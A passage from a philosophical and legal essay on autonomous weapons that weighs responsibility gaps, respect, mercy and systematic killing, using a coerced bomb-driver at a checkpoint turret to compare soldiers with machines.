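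Imputation would work well for some purposes. A treaty could require the state that activates an autonomous weapon to pay for every civilian the weapon wrongly kills, without proof of fault, and to publish an explanation. States have sometimes paid without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down. But imputation cannot make a person guilty. If a court imprisoned an officer for an error nobody could have foreseen, it would be punishing him because somebody had to be punished. Reed does not describe a mechanism in detail, and she thinks there is very little prospect of getting one.

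Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), argues that artificial intelligence does not inherently create gaps in responsibility, and that any gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He wrote the chapter for a US Defense Department centre, but the views are his own. He holds developers responsible for foreseeable limits and biases, operators for using the system suitably, commanders for authorising it, and states for the laws and institutions around it. A commander who can't explain when a system is reliable should not use it to kill.

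Filler also distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log can show which image the turret analysed and what score it gave. Investigators can use this as evidence against the person who should answer for the death, but the log can't replace that person. If nobody has to answer for the death, officers may treat the program's approval as what Filler calls a "moral car wash".

Filler's claim fits Lavender well, if the intelligence officers' accounts are right. People chose the threshold, the 20-second check and the number of strikes, and others could have chosen differently. The claim is weaker for errors that happen despite good institutions. An army might test a weapon thoroughly, train its officers, keep every log, and still kill a man because of an odd combination of dust and evening light. Filler could reply that the army chose to accept a small risk of such deaths, and it should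 indeed answer for whether that risk was reasonable. But if it was, nobody is to blame for this particular death.

### Do soldiers leave the same gap?

Heller replies to Sparrow that soldiers leave such a gap in responsibility all the time. When a soldier kills a child because he honestly believes her toy is a grenade, nobody is guilty of a war crime, and no commander can be liable for failing to prevent one. Anyone who objects to machines on this ground needs to show that machines would cause more deaths of this kind than soldiers do. The aftermath of the Kabul strike supports Heller's argument.

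But Heller and Sparrow compare the machine with different soldiers. Heller compares it with one who makes a mistake. In Sparrow's example, the aircraft detects that the soldiers are surrendering and bombs them anyway. A pilot who did that would be a murderer, but investigators would probably look for a software fault in the aircraft. So some killings that would be crimes if a soldier committed them would count as malfunctions if a machine did.

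How much this matters depends on what we want from accountability. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 people, 90 by honest mistake and ten deliberately, and courts convict someone for two of the ten. Machines doing the same work wrongly kill 60, all through malfunctions nobody could have foreseen, and nobody is convicted. The machines do worse if we count the share of deaths that lead to a conviction, but they reduce the number of unpunished deaths from 98 to 60, and the 40 people spared would presumably prefer them.

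But punishment can also deter other soldiers and show a victim's family that their country regards the killing as a crime. An army also has less reason to be careful if nobody's career or freedom is at risk. These are good reasons to punish officers and developers who ignore known faults, and they are stronger after the first death. An officer who keeps a turret running after it has shot a farmer carrying a long-handled tool can't claim he didn't know it might shoot another. One soldier's honest mistake is much weaker evidence of what the next soldier will do.

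A soldier can also answer questions about what he thought he saw, and he may apologise. But he may lie or have forgotten what happened. A machine's log is less likely to be self-serving than his account, provided the army doesn't edit or lose it.

### The father, killed twice

The father whose son the armed group is holding drives his bomb towards the barrier. If a soldier or the turret shoots him while he is still driving at it, there is usually no crime, because he is a lawful target. A soldier who shoots him may still regret it deeply. An officer who knew about the kidnapping and told nobody deserves moral blame, whether the soldier or the turret fired.

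Suppose instead that the father stops just past the second sign, gets out, walks away from the truck and raises his hands. He has now surrendered, and killing him is unlawful.

| Person | A soldier shoots him | The turret shoots him |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever fired or activated the weapon | Guilty of a war crime if he saw the surrender and fired anyway; not if he honestly thought the father was reaching for a detonator | Guilty if he knew the turret would fire on people who surrendered; if he knew only that it might, the answer depends on the court |
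| Superior officer | Liable if the soldier committed a crime and the officer should have known it was coming, or failed to act on it afterwards | Liable on the same terms, but only if the person who activated the turret committed a crime |
| Developer | Not involved | To blame if he hid a known fault, though hard to convict |
| State | Answerable for an unlawful killing, and should explain it | The same |
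| Leader of the armed group | Guilty of taking a hostage, and to blame for the father's death | The same |

In the second row of the table, the responsibility of the officer who switched on the turret depends on what he knew. Suppose coerced drivers have come to this checkpoint every week, and several have got out with their hands up. If the officer knows this and also knows that the turret cannot recognise surrender, he is close to knowing that it will kill one of them. If this has never happened before, he may only have been reckless, which the Rome Statute generally does not punish. If the developer assured him that the turret recognised surrender and the tests supported this, he has done nothing wrong.

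The father's family is therefore in much the same position whether a soldier killed him by honest mistake or a well-tested turret did. They are owed an explanation, and perhaps money, but no one in the army will go to prison. A soldier who kills the father out of revenge, however, can stand trial for murder if his comrades are willing to testify. A turret does not act out of revenge, and an officer who wanted to use one for revenge would have to leave traces in its settings or orders.

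The leader of the armed group has the least excuse. He committed a war crime by taking the son hostage to force the father to act, and he sent the father where somebody was likely to kill him. Under the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone else, even if the other person is innocent. The leader is equally guilty whether a soldier or a machine fired the shot. He may never face a court, because somebody would first have to identify and catch him.

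If the father had driven on, set off the bomb and survived, he could have been prosecuted. Killing enemy soldiers is not in itself a war crime, so he would most likely have faced a murder charge in a national court. English law, for example, does not accept duress as a defence to murder. Even the Rome Statute's more generous rule might not have helped him, since he would have meant to kill four soldiers to save one son. A court would have heard evidence about the threat before deciding his case, whereas the soldiers at the barrier had no duty to consider such evidence before they fired.

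## Whether it matters who decides if errors are equal

A soldier's honest mistake and a turret's malfunction would leave the father's family in much the same legal position, but the family might still feel that it was worse for a machine to kill him. To test that feeling, suppose an army posts soldiers at half its checkpoints and turrets at the other half. Over a year, each half has the same traffic, the same number of attacks and ten civilians wrongly killed. If using the turrets is still worse, the reason cannot be that they make more mistakes, so better sensors would not remove it.

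Philosophers call objections of this kind deontological. Skerker and colleagues define them as objections that would hold even if autonomous weapons achieved a just cause with the fewest casualties on every side. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC regards them as the lasting arguments against these weapons, because they apply no matter how sophisticated the technology becomes.

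### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that anyone who kills in war must act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all. On the usual philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably depend on consciousness. The demand for right reasons is old. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his actions.

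Suppose two soldiers at neighbouring checkpoints each shoot a volunteer who is driving a bomb at the barrier. One fires to save his friends. The other hates the driver's people and has been hoping for an excuse. The hateful soldier is a worse man, and his officers should worry about what he will do next. But if killing were permissible only for the right reasons, he should have let the bomb through, since he could hardly have changed his motives in ten seconds, and few people would accept that conclusion.

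Purves and Jenkins later conceded, in their paper with Skerker, that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones, such as hatred, either. Nobody knows how many soldiers kill from evil motives, but if most did, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines.

No one complains that a bullet lacks good intentions, because the person who fires it can have them. The officer who switches on the turret may likewise want to protect the soldiers asleep behind it. Purves and colleagues could reply that he has a reason to switch it on but none to kill this particular driver, whom he has never seen. But a gunner shelling a ridge also has no reason to kill the particular people there, whom he has never seen. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, the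 philosopher Erich Riesen argues that these weapons are extensions of human decision-making, not agents. On his view, what matters is how reliably they carry out moral judgements that people made beforehand, and only testing can show that.

The answer depends largely on whether the permission to kill comes from the killer's state of mind or from the position of the person killed. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, traces the focus on the killer's intentions to Aquinas and contrasts it with theories based on whether the target is liable to attack. McMahan's theory is of the second kind, so someone who accepts it has little reason to mind that the turret has no motives.

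### Respect for the person killed

In "Robots and Respect" (2016), Sparrow objects to how robot weapons change the relationship between the killer and the person he kills. Drawing on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that a just attack must acknowledge whatever makes the enemy a proper target. When a robot picks the target, Sparrow thinks, nobody has really decided whether that person should live or die. He considers this profoundly disrespectful and would class such weapons as evil in themselves.

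Skerker and colleagues are not convinced, because poison gas and napalm cause gratuitous suffering, whereas a bullet from a turret hurts no more than one from a rifle. They also think Nagel was mainly concerned with the person attacked. On their reading, an attacker respects people by targeting them for something they chose, such as becoming soldiers, and disrespects them by targeting them for their ethnic group or location. A turret that attacked only armed people could meet this standard better than a pilot who destroyed a district.

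But the father did not freely choose to drive the bomb. If respect means targeting people for their choices, a soldier who shoots him treats him little better than the turret does.

Skerker and colleagues base their own objection on a contract they describe between soldiers. Under this contract, a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers, so an ordinary civilian who shot him would usually wrong him. They argue that he cannot give up this right to a machine, because the recipient must be capable of having duties. Having duties requires understanding what a life is worth to the person living it, which people learn from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine could lack this understanding even if it imitated a conscientious soldier perfectly.

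The officer cannot transfer his permission to the machine either. A client who lets an accountant read her financial papers has not agreed that he can send them to another firm. On this view, an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon wrongs even the lawful targets it kills.

This version avoids the difficulty about motives, because it requires only that the killer be capable of moral reasoning, as even the hateful soldier is. It also treats long-range missiles differently, because a missile officer on a submarine makes the targeting decision and can think about its gravity, even though he never sees the people he kills.

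However, the argument implies that an army could escape the objection by making its weapons cruder, which is an odd result for an argument about respect. Skerker and colleagues accept that a crude autonomous weapon is just a tool with which the officer kills. They object only to sophisticated weapons, which follow the rules of war well enough that the officer is handing the task over to them. So a turret that fired at anything moving fast would not break the contract, though it might well be unlawful on other grounds, but adding a check for raised hands would make it break the contract.

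The objection also has little force for people who reject the contract. McMahan thinks that a volunteer for an unjust cause loses his right through his own conduct, whether or not he ceded it to anyone. The father never joined the contract and has given neither the soldier nor the turret permission to kill him.

Leveringhaus doubts that killing by machine is less respectful than much of the killing armies already do. An autonomous weapon may hit one soldier rather than the man next to him for no reason that anyone can discover, but an artilleryman who fires a mortar shell at enemy positions kills just as arbitrarily, because the shell hits whoever happens to be there. In NATO's war over Kosovo, bomber pilots flew at 15,000 feet and released their bombs at set coordinates without seeing the people below. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity or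 none does.

Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that dignity concerns how someone becomes a target, not what the explosion does to the body. They hold that people should be free from attack by systems that cannot weigh their moral worth. This distinguishes the turret from a rifleman who looks at the driver before he fires, but not from the mortar, because the artilleryman does not weigh the worth of each person under his shell. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names did not weigh each person's worth either.

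Dignity might also matter in law. Under the Martens Clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a binding test for weapons or only ethical guidance. In 2018 the ICRC noted that opinion polls suggested general opposition to autonomous weapons, and a stronger reaction to them than to remote-controlled ones. But revulsion does not show what is wrong because, as Leveringhaus points out, people can be disgusted by harmless things and undisturbed by serious wrongs.

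### Mercy and the power not to kill

Leveringhaus has his own objection, which does not depend on dignity. A soldier ordered to kill can refuse, but an autonomous weapon that has selected someone will carry out its program, with nobody there to have second thoughts. He thinks it may be better to spare even a person who has no right to be spared, because "rights do not always tell the whole moral story". An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI adds that once machines replace soldiers entirely, neither the person deploying the weapon nor the person facing it can reasonably believe a non-lethal outcome is still possible.

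Who decides matters a great deal to the father, because killing him does not usually count as an error. The law protected all ten of the people wrongly killed at each half of the checkpoints. Suppose 20 drivers delivering bombs under threat also came to each half. The soldiers spare five of them, by shouting from behind a wall or waiting a second longer, and nobody else dies as a result. The turrets spare none. An army that counts only unlawful attacks will record the same number of errors for the soldiers and the turrets, although the turrets have killed five more coerced people. The law permits soldiers to shoot these drivers but does not require it, so the drivers' lives may depend on somebody's discretion.

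Heller rejects the claim that a lack of compassion prevents autonomous weapons from complying with the law. His exhausted recruit can feel compassion but may well feel fear or rage instead. Soldiers also show mercy unevenly. Robert Graves did not shoot the bathing German, but his sergeant did. Soldiers may wait a second longer before firing on a driver who reminds them of their own fathers than on a foreigner.

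If soldiers owe coerced drivers restraint, as McMahan and Sutherland think, the drivers' lives should not depend on the soldiers' moods. An army could program some restraint into the turret, such as sounding a siren first, aiming at the engine, and holding fire while a driver stands alone in the open. Riesen's article supports this with Arkin's point that an army can accept losing a machine. The article also mentions an engineer's hope for a "dream machine" that would attack weapons instead of the people holding them. Rules like these might spare more than five of the 20 drivers.

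Programmed rules would cover only the reasons for mercy that someone had thought of in advance. A person with the power to call off an attack could also act on unforeseen reasons, given enough time, though Leveringhaus admits that an operator's real chance of overriding a weapon may be extremely small.

Leveringhaus also accepts that we may give up mercy to save lives, because nobody has a right to mercy. He would let machines replace soldiers if this reduced casualties enough, and he puts the burden of proof on the machines' defenders. His argument is strongest when the turrets wrongly kill as many civilians as the soldiers do, because they then save no civilians to make up for the loss of mercy.

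### Killing by system

Renic and Schwarz worry more about what happens when armies kill systematically than about any single death. They object to killing in which classifying people and eliminating them efficiently become the main concerns, but not to all organisation, since the laws of war are themselves a kind of system. Their examples come from colonial wars, Nazi Germany and Vietnam, though they deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

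In Vietnam, Robert McNamara's Defense Department measured progress largely by counting enemy dead. This encouraged American troops to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and to suspect anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes.

Renic and Schwarz use three processes described by the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how people come to take part in such killing. Authorisation means someone in authority approves the violence, so those who carry it out feel the decision is not theirs. Routinisation turns the work into small technical tasks that leave few occasions for doubt. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem less than human. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons would strengthen all three, because operators defer to a program that seems neutral, have only seconds to intervene, and see the target as a statistical pattern. Such weapons might therefore make cold, orderly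 killing easier even if they prevent murders committed in rage.

But people did the killing in all of these historical cases, often at close range, so they are better evidence against quotas and loose categories than against letting a machine fire. American drones had human pilots, yet Barack Obama said of the drone programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". An army could use a few autonomous weapons carefully and without a quota, or it could carelessly pursue a quota with rifles alone. Still, an error rate doesn't measure how many attacks an army makes or how broadly it defines the enemy.

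Schwarz (2026) complains in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that work on "responsible AI" focuses on legal compliance. She thinks responsibility is a relationship in which people answer to one another as human beings. She would ask whether current practice is "likely to propel us into a more violent future".

It is hard to tell whether autonomous weapons would lead to more wars. Some critics fear that governments will start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers die. Riesen replies that the worry applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be different. Leveringhaus also doubts that anyone can tell whether a particular weapon causes more wars, but he expects these weapons to suit small, covert attacks that escape public scrutiny.

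The danger of repression does not depend on errors, since robots that worked perfectly could attack exactly the people a dictator chose. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) observes that "tyrants cannot always count on human armies", and gives the example of the communists whose coup to restore the old Soviet order failed because troops would not fire on the people. It warns that a dictator with robots could crack down without fearing that his troops would turn on him.

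Soldiers have fired on crowds too often for anyone to rely on them to refuse. But a ruler cannot remove their ability to refuse, whereas he could remove a restriction from a robot's software. Even a government that would never misuse such weapons might leave them to a successor that would.

### Which attacks the objections cover

These objections don't apply to a ship's gun that shoots down a missile, because nobody dies. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, says that about 40 armed forces have used automated systems of this general kind since the early 1980s. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he also describes missiles that a pilot launches towards a suspected radar, which they then find without supervision. Such a missile is aimed at an object but may kill the radar's crew, or patients if the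 radar is on a hospital roof.

| Objection | Automated attack on an object, such as a crewed radar | Automated attack on a person | Distant killing by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reasons | Applies if someone dies | Applies | Does not apply, since whoever fires can have good reasons |
| Sparrow on respect | Applies less clearly, since the weapon does not select people | Applies | Applies to artillery and high-altitude bombing, if Leveringhaus is right |
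| Rights ceded only to people | Unclear for the crew | Applies if the weapon is sophisticated | Does not apply |
| Mercy | Applies weakly, since a human attacker would seldom see the crew | Applies | Applies in part, since a pilot can still decide not to fire |
| Systematic killing | Applies weakly | Applies | Applies when armies kill by quota or from lists |
| Refusal to fire on civilians | Hardly applies, since a radar-seeking missile is little use against a crowd | Applies | Applies in part, since a ruler would need fewer willing people |

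Only the argument from right reasons counts fully against every automated attack that kills someone, and it has difficulty accounting for the hateful soldier. The other arguments are strongest against weapons that target people, which supports the ICRC's call to ban those weapons. After the Geneva conference in November 2026, Cordula Droege, an ICRC director, described machines targeting human beings as a moral line that nobody may cross, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian report citing the Guardian.

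That month, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that a machine must never have the power to decide whether a human being survives, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Taken literally, this broader principle could rule out the radar-seeking missile too. But the ban he recommended covers only weapons designed or used to target people.

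### The case for using the more accurate system

Riesen thinks that equal errors are enough to favour the turrets. In 2010, Strawser defended remotely piloted drones on the principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to the risks of psychological harm and moral blame. If a turret is no worse than a soldier, using it saves a young man from danger and from having killed a farmer by mistake. Designers, testers and regulators would share the blame instead. Riesen argues that this is better than leaving it all with one person, just as it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100.

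Strawser thinks the objections to autonomous weapons override his principle. A remotely controlled gun would also keep the soldier out of danger, so the extra case for autonomy depends mainly on sparing soldiers guilt and mental harm. But expecting to feel guilty gives people a reason to be careful, and spreading guilt thinly weakens that reason. Riesen answers that shared responsibility cannot make a machine careless. It could still make the machine's designers and testers careless.

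The case for the turrets is much stronger if they make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Heller has predicted that machines will one day fight more ethically and humanely than soldiers do, though he accepts in a reply to his critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), that people need to be realistic about what the weapons can do now. A co-founder of Foundation, a company committed to making robot soldiers, has also made a moral case for them, though he has an obvious interest in doing so. He said there was "a moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*

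Bonnie Docherty, the lead author of a Human Rights Watch report, takes the opposite view in the organization's *‘Killer Robots’ Threaten Human Rights During War, Peace* (2025). She grants that soldiers and police "often egregiously violate human rights" but says replacing them with machines would be worse. She also believes that machines cannot comply with human rights, so she is not assuming that they make as few errors as people.

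Suppose better software reduces the turrets' wrongful killings from ten to six, while the soldiers still wrongly kill ten. Anyone who would keep the soldiers has to justify four more civilian deaths. On Skerker and colleagues' argument, the justification would be that the army wrongs every volunteer bomber its turrets kill. But those volunteers would probably have died at the soldiers' checkpoints too, and it is hard to believe that their claim to be killed by a human outweighs four farmers' lives. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether objections like theirs outweigh better results.

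A stricter deontologist would refuse to violate one person's dignity no matter how many others this would save. Anyone who accepts four extra deaths for that reason should be very sure that the turrets violate the volunteers' dignity, and the comparison with artillery leaves a lot of doubt about that.

The coerced drivers are a better reason to hesitate, because the turrets kill all 20 of them and the soldiers kill 15. If a coerced driver's death has a moral weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, compared with a protected civilian's, the soldiers' total is 10 + 15*w* and the turrets' is 6 + 20*w*. The turrets therefore do better only if *w* is below 0.8. Someone who thinks the father keeps nearly all of his claim not to be killed should prefer the soldiers, even though they make more legal mistakes.

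If the army could program the turrets to spare just two of the 20 drivers without causing other deaths, their total would fall to 6 + 18*w*. The turrets would then do better than the soldiers whatever the value of *w*. But the army may also be able to give the soldiers a barrier up the road and a program that checks their decisions. If these soldiers wrongly killed only three civilians and spared ten of the drivers, the duty to reduce wrongful deaths would favour using them over the turrets.
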